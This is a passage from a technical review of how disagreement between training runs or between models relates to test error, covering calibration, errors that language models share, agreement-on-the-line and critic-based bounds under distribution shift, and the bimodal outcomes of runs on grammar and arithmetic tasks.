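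The pragmatist's case is strongest when researchers can test every input. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so they can check them all. They cannot test every string of brackets or every English sentence. In the models that Wen and colleagues trained, imbalance would have looked harmless in tests on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, but it was associated with errors on strings of 400.

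## Disagreement between runs as an estimate of test error

Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers mislabelled about 10% of their test images, and two of them typically disagreed on about 10.6%. If these two rates always matched, a developer could estimate a model's error without labelling any test data, by training the model twice and counting how often the two versions disagree.

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, drew two training sets of the same size from one source and trained a model on each until it made no training errors. On new inputs, the two models disagreed about as often as each was wrong. This held for neural networks and for older methods such as decision trees. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, then found that disagreement also nearly matches test error for two runs on the same training data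 that differ only in their seed. They call this match the generalization disagreement equality.

### Half of the errors must be shared

Let E be the error rate of each run, D their disagreement rate, and J the share of inputs that both get wrong. If there are only two possible labels, the runs disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so

D = 2(E − J)

D can range from 0, when the two runs make all the same mistakes (J = E), to 2E, when they share none (J = 0). It equals E only if J = E/2, meaning that when one run is wrong, the other is also wrong half of the time.

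If two runs each had an error rate of 10% and their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on 1% of inputs and would disagree on 18%. For the disagreement rate D to equal the test error, they must both be wrong on 5% of inputs, which is half of each run's mistakes. One might expect two runs trained on the same data to share far more than half, which would push D towards zero.

In Nakkiran and Bansal's data, runs disagreed more often than they erred on many inputs and less often on many others. These differences cancelled out only over the whole test set. This ruled out a simple explanation they had considered, that every input is either so easy that all runs get it right or so hard that every run guesses at random. If that were true, D and E would match on every input, because a random guess disagrees with another random guess as often as it disagrees with the correct label.

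### Calibration and the two-label proof

Jiang and colleagues attributed this balance to calibration. Suppose the labels are A and B, and consider the inputs that a fraction q of runs label A. If we pick two runs at random, the probability that the first labels such an input A and the second labels it B is q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely. The expected disagreement on these inputs is therefore 2q(1 − q).

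Suppose, as Jordan did, that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that A is the correct label for a share q of these inputs. A randomly chosen run is wrong with probability 1 − q on the inputs where A is correct, and with probability q on the rest. Its total error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement. The two are equal for every value of q, so they are equal over the whole test set.

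If A is instead correct for some other share r of the inputs, the error becomes r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q, and a little algebra gives

error − disagreement = (q − r)(2q − 1)

| Share of runs that say A (q) | Share of inputs where A is correct (r) | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the third row, the runs favour A more strongly than they should, and disagreement understates the error by 12 percentage points. In the last row, the extreme case, all the runs agree but a tenth of their answers are wrong, so disagreement reveals none of the errors.

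The proof does not depend on how the models work or where the randomness comes from. For more than two labels, Jiang and colleagues need only a weaker form of calibration that pools the labels. Among all cases where some label receives a share q of the votes, that label must be correct in a share q of them. They also prove that error and disagreement differ by at most the calibration error, which measures how far the runs depart from this condition.

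Calibration is sufficient for average disagreement to equal average test error, but it isn't necessary, because deviations from calibration can cancel. In one example from the paper, 10% of runs predict A on half of the inputs and 20% predict A on the other half, so the average disagreement is 0.25. If A is correct for 25% of the first half and none of the second, the runs are badly calibrated on both halves, but their average error is also 0.25.

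### The evidence from image classifiers

Jiang and colleagues tested the equality mainly on ResNet-18. They trained it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small pictures in 100 categories) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) until it classified every training image correctly. They varied settings such as the network's width, the learning rate and the number of examples per training step. Across these settings, the test error of runs trained on the same data was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement.

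Disagreement also tracked differences in error between settings. On CIFAR-10, it accounted for 98% of the variation in error when runs differed in initial weights and 94% when they differed in data order. Part of that fit came from the large gap between networks trained with and without randomly altered images. Within each of those groups, disagreement accounted for 73% to 92% of the variation.

To measure the match more precisely, they trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, using 10,000 training images.

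| What differed between runs | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-10 disagreement (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) | CIFAR-100 disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6 | 34.8 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Training images only | 34.1 | 35.4 | 68.2 | 69.8 |
| Initial weights only | 33.7 | 30.7 | 68.1 | 59.5 |
| Data order only | 33.5 | 30.2 | 67.9 | 58.8 |

Disagreement closely matched test error when the runs trained on different images. When they trained on the same images, disagreement was lower than test error by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. Calibration was also two to three times worse for these runs, as the theory predicts. But the theory's bound on the gap is loose. For CIFAR-10 runs that differed in initial weights, the bound was almost 10 points and the actual gap was 3.

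The theorem concerns averages over many runs, and two runs are far too few to form a calibrated group. Even so, the disagreement between a single pair usually gave a fair estimate of test error. In one comparison, disagreement and error differed by 11% on average, and averaging over four pairs reduced this to about 3%. Jiang and colleagues could not fully explain why one pair gives such a good estimate. The match was noticeably worse for simple networks trained on all of MNIST, but it was close again when they cut the training set to 2,000 images.

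### The charge of circularity

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theorem adds little to its own assumption. Suppose that 80% of runs choose label A and the rest choose B, and that the correct label is also random, with an 80% chance of being A. A run would then be wrong with probability 0.32, which is also the disagreement rate. So disagreement is the error that the runs would have if their vote shares were the true probabilities of the labels. Saying that it equals the actual error amounts to saying that the vote shares are right on average, or, in Kirsch and Gal's terms, that the runs are calibrated in expectation.

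The theorem therefore also applies to a single network that outputs probabilities, because two answers sampled from those probabilities can replace the answers from two separate runs. Jiang and colleagues make the same point.

The practical objection is that checking whether the runs are calibrated on a new dataset requires labels, which the method is meant to avoid. A developer who has labels can measure the error directly. Calibration can also vary between inputs. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and gradually added images on which the networks disagreed more. Calibration worsened, even on ordinary test images, so it was least reliable on the inputs where a user would most want a warning.

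Yet in the same experiment, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off instead of growing with the calibration error, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal acknowledge that the calibration measures do not explain this. Their critique therefore weakens the proposed explanation, and its use as a guarantee, more than it weakens the observation that error tracks disagreement.

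Jiang and colleagues read a preprint of the critique and added the circularity problem as a caveat to the final version of their paper. They reply that calibration can apparently be assumed on in-distribution data, but concede that they have no theory of when it holds. Three of them studied that question in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023). They propose a framework in which runs learn different features of the data, derive formulas for accuracy and agreement from it, and use it to construct natural data distributions on which the equality fails.

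### BERT and ResNet-50 as test cases

Two sets of runs described earlier can be used to check whether in-distribution calibration is a safe assumption. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, and D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Neither group set out to test whether disagreement equals test error, so the comparison below is calculated from their published figures.

The last column gives the smallest possible share of one run's misclassified examples that a second run also misclassifies. Two runs always disagree when exactly one of them is right, so J is at least E − D/2 for any number of labels.

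| Runs | Disagreement (%) | Error (%) | Disagreement ÷ error | Minimum share of errors in common (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, new initial weights | 30.7 | 33.7 | 0.91 | 54 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, new initial weights | 59.5 | 68.1 | 0.87 | 56 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 16.0 | 24.1 | 0.66 | 67 |
| BERT on MNLI | 6.9 | about 16 | 0.43 | 78 |

Disagreement between runs underestimates test error, giving two-thirds of the true value for ResNet-50 and less than half for BERT. In both cases, the test data came from the same source as the training data.

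Errors that every run makes are the simplest cause of the gap between test error and disagreement. All 100 BERT runs were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 MNLI examples, about a third of the average run's errors. On the remaining examples, the error is about 11% and the disagreement is at most 7.3%. That still leaves a gap of 4 points, down from 9, so there must also be many examples that most, but not all, runs get wrong.

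Errors that all runs share make disagreement underestimate test error, and other inputs can offset this only slightly. Suppose a task has two labels and a fraction e of runs gets an input wrong. That input adds e to the expected error and 2e(1 − e) to the expected disagreement. If every run gets it wrong, it adds 1 to the error and nothing to the disagreement. For the totals to match, other inputs must add more disagreement than error. The difference is at most 1/8 per input, reached when a quarter of the runs get the input wrong, so it takes at least eight such inputs to balance one error that all runs share.

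The reason these runs share so many errors is less clear. One possible cause is that all of McCoy and colleagues' runs started from the same pretrained copy. But even with new pretraining seeds, Sellam and colleagues' models disagreed on only 9.9% of MNLI examples, well below 16%. A shared starting point also doesn't always push disagreement well below error. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned networks from one pretrained copy on photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches. When they tested each network on the kind of picture it had trained on, disagreement was slightly higher than error in all four cases (6.9% versus 5.2% for paintings).

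The amount of training may matter more. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) points out that the evidence for the equality comes from models that make no errors on their training data. The BERT models were trained for only three passes through the data, so they probably still made some errors on it.

Suppose human annotators label a group of similar inputs A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If every run learns to answer A, the runs never disagree, and their error is 30%. If each run instead reproduces the annotators' inconsistency, answering A on its own random 70% of the inputs, disagreement and error are both 42%. Disagreement equals error only in the second case, where the runs are less accurate. Networks that fit every training label, including the unusual ones, may behave more like the second case than networks whose training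 stops earlier.

Eaton and colleagues' theorem supports the same conclusion, because the agreement it guarantees does not depend on accuracy. Good training can therefore reduce disagreement far below the error rate on a noisy task.

### Language models that fail together

Since 2025, several groups have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes. The models share a great many mistakes, even though they differ from one another much more than repeated runs of one training procedure do.

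*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company or with the same architecture, which suggests that runs differing only in their seed would overlap even more. It was also larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, disagreement will reveal a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

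Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, returned to the inference task on which McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 MNLI items, and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of models and ρ the average correlation:

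k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models of this kind cannot raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. All nine models gave the same label to 319 items, so disagreement on those items was zero, but 29 of the labels (9%) were wrong. When the 100 BERT runs were unanimous on their own test set, they were right at least 92.5% of the time, an error rate of at most 7.5%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the test items differ, and Kohli deliberately included many on which the annotators were divided. They do suggest that the error rate is of a similar order whether many runs agree unanimously or a few different models do.

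Other tasks show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

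The format of a test can hide shared failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports almost no multiple-choice questions that all 67 models got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the same science questions, there were some that every model got wrong. Lucky guesses are a likely reason, since with four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right answer.

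The theorem also covers repeated answers from a single model, so these are a closer analogue of repeated runs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers by GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, to difficult science questions with four options. On average, 89% of the answers to a question were the same, so two answers disagreed at most 21% of the time, but the most common answer was wrong for 52% of the questions. For Claude Opus 4.7, a later Anthropic model, an average of 94% of the answers to a question were the same, and the most common answer was wrong for 42% of the questions. The Claude test was small, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys. Still, both models were wrong far too often for their disagreement to equal their error rate, even approximately.

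### What can be measured without labels

Disagreement still gives a lower bound on the error. When two runs disagree on an example, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error is at least D/2. For the BERT runs this bound is 3.5%, which is not very informative because the actual error is about 16%.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) presents a way to detect some of the errors that models share. Each model is given pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about the false one, and two models that do so on the same pair share that error. The frequency of such cases is a lower bound on shared error, and it requires no labels and no assumption of calibration or independence.

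They applied this method to 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and the method could certify without labels that at least 11% were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. It lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

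The method cannot detect mistakes that both models make consistently. If both accept that 61 is greater than 72 and reject that it is less, their answers look like those of two confident, correct models. Gorbett and colleagues note that a model trained to answer such opposing statements consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the certified error can be close to zero however many mistakes two such models share.

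## Disagreement between models when the data shift

A hospital that buys a new scanner soon has thousands of new images but few confirmed diagnoses for them, so it cannot measure a classifier's error on those images directly. It also cannot assume that the error rate is close to the rate at which two training runs of the classifier disagree, because that depends on calibration, which may not hold on the new images.

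Researchers have developed two other ways to use disagreement. One is to compare how often models agree on familiar and new data, and infer how far accuracy has fallen. The other is to train a second model to disagree with the first as much as possible, which gives an upper bound on the first model's error.

### Accuracy and agreement on the same line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues plotted the in-distribution accuracy of many models against their out-of-distribution accuracy. For many kinds of shift, the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern they named accuracy-on-the-line. The line lets a developer predict a model's out-of-distribution accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy, but fitting it requires labeled out-of-distribution data.

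In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to draw the accuracy line without labels for the new data. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, on both familiar and new data. When the accuracies lay on a line, so did these agreement rates, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. On satellite images from other years and regions, for example, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement, and each line accounted for over 99% of the variation (R² above 0.99). On tissue images from a different hospital (the Camelyon17 dataset), R² was only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. A developer can therefore check whether the agreement rates lie on a line before relying on the method.

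This pattern does not follow from the equality of disagreement and error, because it also holds for networks with different architectures and for checkpoints of a single run, where agreement can differ widely from accuracy. The agreements of other kinds of model, such as random forests, often fall on a line too, but usually not the same line as their accuracies. Baek and colleagues do not explain why neural networks are different.

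### From agreement to an estimate of accuracy

The first step is to rescale every accuracy and agreement with the probit function, Φ⁻¹. It converts a share p into the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and the plotted points then lie closer to a straight line.

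The next step is to fit a line to the pairs of models:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b

The following numbers are invented. Three models, A, B and C, have these agreements, with rescaled values in brackets:

| Pair | Agreement on familiar data | Agreement on new data |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 84.1% (1.00) | 66.3% (0.42) |
| A and C | 89.4% (1.25) | 71.2% (0.56) |
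| B and C | 93.3% (1.50) | 79.4% (0.82) |

The best-fitting line has slope a = 0.8 and intercept b = −0.4. ALine-S, the simpler version of the method, applies this line to each model's accuracy on familiar data. Model A's accuracy on familiar data is 88.5%, or 1.20 after rescaling. Its estimated accuracy on the new data is 0.8 × 1.20 − 0.4 = 0.56, which converts back to 71.2%.

The other version, ALine-D, also uses each pair's own agreement on the new data. For each pair, it estimates the average of the two models' rescaled accuracies as

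agreement on new data + a × (average accuracy on familiar data − agreement on familiar data)

with every term rescaled. The part in brackets measures how far agreement is from accuracy where labels exist, and the formula carries that gap over to the new data. For A and B, whose rescaled accuracies on familiar data are 1.20 and 1.40, the result is 0.42 + 0.8 × (1.30 − 1.00) = 0.66. The three pairs give three equations in three unknowns. With more models, there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D finds the best fit.

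| Model | Accuracy on familiar data | ALine-S estimate | ALine-D estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.5% (1.20) | 71.2% | 69.8% |
| B | 91.9% (1.40) | 76.4% | 78.8% |
| C | 94.5% (1.60) | 81.1% | 80.0% |

### Error against rival methods

Baek and colleagues compared both versions with several other methods. One uses raw agreement on the new data as the estimate of accuracy. Another, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The share of new examples above the same threshold is then the estimate. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

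| New data | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new pictures meant to match CIFAR-10) | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10 with added fog | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Cell images from new laboratory batches | 0.52 | 0.27 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 | 8.31 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
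| Wildlife photographs from new camera sites | 6.01 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

The last two shifts have no strong linear relation, and both versions of the method do much worse there. ALine-D still has the lowest error of the methods in the table on both shifts, although a simpler estimate, the model's average confidence, had a slightly lower error on the wildlife photographs (4.46 points). When the relation is strongly linear, ALine-D's main advantage over ATC is with weak models, whose accuracy ATC often misjudges.

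The method needs at least three models, and fewer than 15 were usually enough. The models can even be checkpoints from a single training run. Using such checkpoints gave average errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 points on ImageNet-V2.

### Which randomness works after fine-tuning

Baek and colleagues mostly used networks that had trained for a long time. Developers now often briefly fine-tune a foundation model, a large pretrained model that they can adapt to many tasks. The resulting models might be so similar that they make the same mistakes on new data and agree too often.

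*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of making such runs differ: new random weights for the output layer, a new order of the training examples, and a new random 10% sample of those examples. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 45% for a true accuracy of 50% counts as a 10% error.

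| What differed between runs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | SNLI (an inference task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer's initial weights | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Data order | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Training examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Only new output weights reliably made the two lines match. With the other two sources, runs agreed almost as often on new data as on familiar data, so the method would overestimate their accuracy on new data. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that on familiar data, disagreement matched error best when runs trained on different images. The amount of training probably explains part of this difference. All three sources worked when the researchers trained ResNet-18 from scratch for up to 200 passes. The differences between sources were also smaller when fine-tuning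 changed all of a model's weights instead of just the output layer.

With a suitable set of runs, the method was often much more accurate than the alternatives. On the questions about Reddit posts, ALine-S had an error of 3.5%, compared with 9.2% for the best alternative. But these comparisons leave out shifts where the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less. On ImageNet photographs blurred as if seen through glass, the line still fit fairly well, with an R² of 0.87, but ALine-D's error was 74%, compared with 16% for ATC.

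### When models agree on the wrong answer

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the agreement method more broadly, comparing it with nine other ways of estimating accuracy on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy. For the agreement method, this correlation was 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.98 on cell images from new batches, but −0.64 on Camelyon17. A developer who chose the model with the highest estimate on Camelyon17 would probably have chosen one of the worse ones.

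The method also did badly when the new data came from a group for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Its rank correlation was −0.53 on chest X-rays of women who were ill and 0.16 on photographs of blond men. Most blond people in the training photographs were women, so networks learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently labelled blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues then tested the method on single categories of a different dataset with no strong shortcut and got correlations of 0.68 to 0.92. They conclude that shortcuts, rather than narrow groups as such, play a key role in the failures.

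The 100 BERT runs are an extreme case in which agreement rose while accuracy collapsed. Their average accuracy on the non-entailed passive pairs in HANS was 1%, so two typical runs must both have answered "entailment" at least 98% of the time. On ordinary MNLI data, two runs agreed 93% of the time. Anyone who used agreement to judge difficulty would have concluded that the passive sentences were easier.

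The linear relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on new data can also be negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. When half of the training labels were also subject to random noise and the networks trained until they fitted every label, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on new data. Without the noise, or when training stopped before the networks had memorised it, the relation stayed positive, so the misleading clue alone did not reverse it. Baek and colleagues left negative relations for later study, so their evidence does not show that a linear relation in agreement between models would reveal a negative relation in accuracy.

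### Why the line says little about seeds

These lines come from collections of models with widely different accuracies, but runs of one training procedure have almost the same in-distribution accuracy. For example, the BERT runs' MNLI scores differ by at most 0.05 after rescaling. Even on a line with a slope of 1, which is steeper than any accuracy line in Baek and colleagues' main results, that gap would correspond to a difference of at most two percentage points on new data. The runs actually differed by up to 50 points on the non-entailed HANS pairs with lexical overlap.

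A line can fit a large collection of models well and still miss differences between seeds. Suppose the models' accuracies on new data have a standard deviation of 15 points, and seeds scatter them around the line with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the figure for ResNet-50 on pixelated images. R² would then be 1 − 2.4²/15², or 0.97, which is above the 0.95 threshold. But the same line would explain almost none of the variation among runs that differ only in seed. When the method was extended to foundation models, the number of training passes was deliberately varied to produce the different in-distribution accuracies needed for a meaningful line.

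ALine-S would therefore give every seed nearly the same estimate. ALine-D could separate them, because it uses each run's own agreement on the new data, but it might rank them in the wrong order. When most runs follow the shortcut, a run that has learned to resist it disagrees with them and so looks unreliable. On HANS pairs with the subject and object swapped, the best BERT run (66% accuracy) must disagree with an average run (19%) on at least 47% of the pairs, while the worst (0%) disagrees with that same run on only 19%.

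### Bounds from a model trained to disagree

The alternative is to search for disagreement deliberately. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second model, called a critic, to agree with the classifier on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The critic represents a possible set of true labels that fits what is known but makes the classifier look as bad as possible. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's disagreement with the classifier on new data minus its disagreement on familiar data, and the bound is

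error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + disagreement discrepancy + sampling allowance

In an invented example, a classifier has an 8% error rate on familiar data, and a critic disagrees with it on 2% of familiar inputs and 30% of new ones, a discrepancy of 28 points. With 10,000 examples of each kind, a bound that holds with 99% probability must allow about 3.4 points for sampling error. Adding this allowance and the discrepancy to the 8% error rate gives an upper bound of about 39.4% for the error on new data.

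This holds only if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the one the true labels would produce. The critic is a simple linear function of the classifier's own internal features or outputs. If those features still record hair colour, a critic might reveal that the classifier does not use it and indicate errors on blond men, even though every run agrees. The critic cannot recover information that the features have lost.

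Across a wide range of image shifts, the version that used the classifier's outputs gave a valid bound 98.9% of the time, whereas ATC's estimate was at least as high as the true error only 30% of the time. The bound was less precise, differing from the true error by 15.0 points on average, compared with 6.7 for ATC. It was valid only 75% of the time for networks trained to make familiar and new data look alike internally. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this drop because such training hides the differences that a critic relies on.

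*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, the loss Rosenfeld and Garg use to train the critic can leave it short of the largest possible discrepancy, even with unlimited data. The bound is then too low. The paper's corrected loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 comparisons, but at very high confidence levels the bounds still failed more often than they should. *ODD* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, a bound that is too pessimistic, by discouraging the critic from disagreeing on new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

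Another recent approach uses outside evidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing estimates become unreliable under shift because they depend on the model being evaluated, and adds guidance from a separate foundation model. This should help most when the second model makes different mistakes. Shared mistakes are harder to detect on new data. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out the false statements among those that two language models both accept. Given one false and one true statement, it ranked the false one as more suspect 82% of the time on familiar datasets but only 64% to 66% of the time on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

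## Whether runs learn different rules or differ by degree

Suppose that 100 runs of one training procedure average 50% on a stress test. Half might score 0% and the other half 100%, which would suggest that the procedure produces two kinds of model with opposite rules. Or the scores might spread evenly around 50%, which would suggest that the runs all mix the same rules in different proportions. To tell these cases apart, researchers need many runs and a test on which each rule would produce a specific score. They have mostly used small grammar and arithmetic tasks, because training hundreds of networks on them is feasible.

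### Two rules for forming a question

One such test uses question formation, the task of turning a statement into a question. McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 1,200 networks on this task in 2018. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network that moves the first auxiliary to the front produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while one that moves the main verb's auxiliary correctly produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

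The training questions fit both the rule "move the main auxiliary" and the rule "move the first auxiliary". In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", for example, "does" is both the main auxiliary and the first. The stress test uses only sentences on which the rules differ, so a network that always moves the main auxiliary scores 100% and one that always moves the first scores 0%.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained 100 copies of each of several recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sentence one word at a time. In one architecture, accuracy on the stress test ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across seeds, with a median of 0.64. They scored only the first word of each question, because most networks made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. The first word was nearly always one of the two auxiliaries, so a network that scored 0.17 usually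 moved the first auxiliary.

None of these runs followed either rule all the time. The range and median do not show whether the runs in between form groups. The architecture also had a large effect. The median for the LSTM, a common type of network, was 0.05, but it rose to 0.43 when McCoy and colleagues kept the network's internal values within a fixed range.

### How other sentences determine the rule

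Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on the same task in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, with 50 seeds for each version of the training data. The networks had to form questions and also copy some statements unchanged. The questions always fitted both rules, but the copied statements could contain structures that never appeared in the questions.

Some of these statements were centre-embedded, meaning a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". A network that matches each verb with the nearest noun will predict "is" after "cabinet". To predict "are", it has to track which subject the verb belongs to. In the other statements, called right-branching, the extra clause comes at the end, so nearby words are enough to predict the verb.

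All the networks scored 100% on ordinary test questions, but the statements they copied determined which rule they used to form questions. When none of those statements were centre-embedded, none of the 50 runs learned the main-auxiliary rule. When all of them were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it.

Small changes to the mix had large effects. Making 1% of the copied statements right-branching noticeably reduced a network's chance of learning the main-auxiliary rule. With 99% right-branching statements, the networks consistently learned the first-auxiliary rule. When the researchers removed the last 1% of centre-embedded statements, accuracy was about 25%, close to guessing, so the networks had learned neither rule.

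Qin and colleagues attribute that last result to a lack of variety, since right-branching statements all have much the same structure. They tested this by varying the number of distinct sentence structures among centre-embedded statements. With fewer than five, the networks applied the main-auxiliary rule only to structures they had seen. With at least 50, they reliably learned it as a general rule. Between about 5 and 20, training was unstable.

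### Runs that do not settle on a rule

In an unstable run, accuracy on the stress test rises and falls while accuracy on ordinary questions stays at 100%. Qin and colleagues measured these swings with total variation, the average size of the change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. A run that scores 90%, 40%, 80% and 60% at successive checkpoints changes by 50, 40 and 20 points, so its total variation is about 37 points.

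Every stable run ended at either 100% or 0%, whatever the mix of statements. The less stable a run was, the less consistently it followed either rule. More runs were unstable when the mix was balanced. Qin and colleagues attribute this to competition between the two kinds of statement, which favour different rules.

Arithmetic shows a similar pattern. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits while also training on related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits. Accuracy on the shorter sums rose quickly and stayed high. On sums of 17 to 32 digits, it fluctuated during training and varied considerably across five runs that differed only in their initial weights.

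The final score of an unstable run therefore depends partly on when training stops. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the final scores fall clearly into two groups only if they exclude the unstable runs, which are the most likely to score in the middle. Their results show that runs that settle learn one of two rules, but many runs do not settle before training ends.

### Counting and addition with hundreds of seeds

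In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained enough networks to see the shape of the whole distribution. In their counting task, a network receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The researchers trained the networks on sequences of length up to 30 and tested them at length 60. For addition, they trained on lengths up to 35 and tested at 40. To make addition easier to learn, they had the networks write the answer backwards and provided markers showing which digits belonged together.

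One study trained 250 networks of each size on counting and 200 of each size on addition. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one for runs that could handle the longer sequences and one for runs that mostly failed on them.

The smallest networks formed only one cluster, because all of them failed. Single-layer networks counted almost perfectly at the lengths used in training, but none could count to length 60, however wide they were. A group of successful runs appeared abruptly when the networks reached three layers or, in a separate set of six-layer networks, two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at that size still failed, and the share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew.

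### How a gradual change in odds looks like a sudden jump

This is relevant to a dispute about emergent capabilities, which seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they cannot see whether a smaller model would have gained the capability in another run.

In an invented example, a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and the share of successful runs rises steadily with model size.

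| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score of all runs | Most common score | One possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 40% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 72% | 90% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, as in the last column, and a 39% chance of seeing a larger model do worse than a smaller one at least once. Neither result would show that the odds rise steadily.

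Zhao and colleagues found both sudden jumps and nearly straight lines when they plotted individual seeds across model sizes. But the same seed number produces unrelated initial weights at different sizes, so each point on such a curve is effectively a new random draw rather than the same run at another size.

Single runs can mislead in the same way when the amount of data changes. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) increased the amount of supervision in one experiment with a single seed and found a plateau followed by a jump. The plateau disappeared when the results were averaged over three seeds. Two of the 24 runs failed almost completely, both with relatively little supervision, but three runs per setting are too few to estimate how often that happens.

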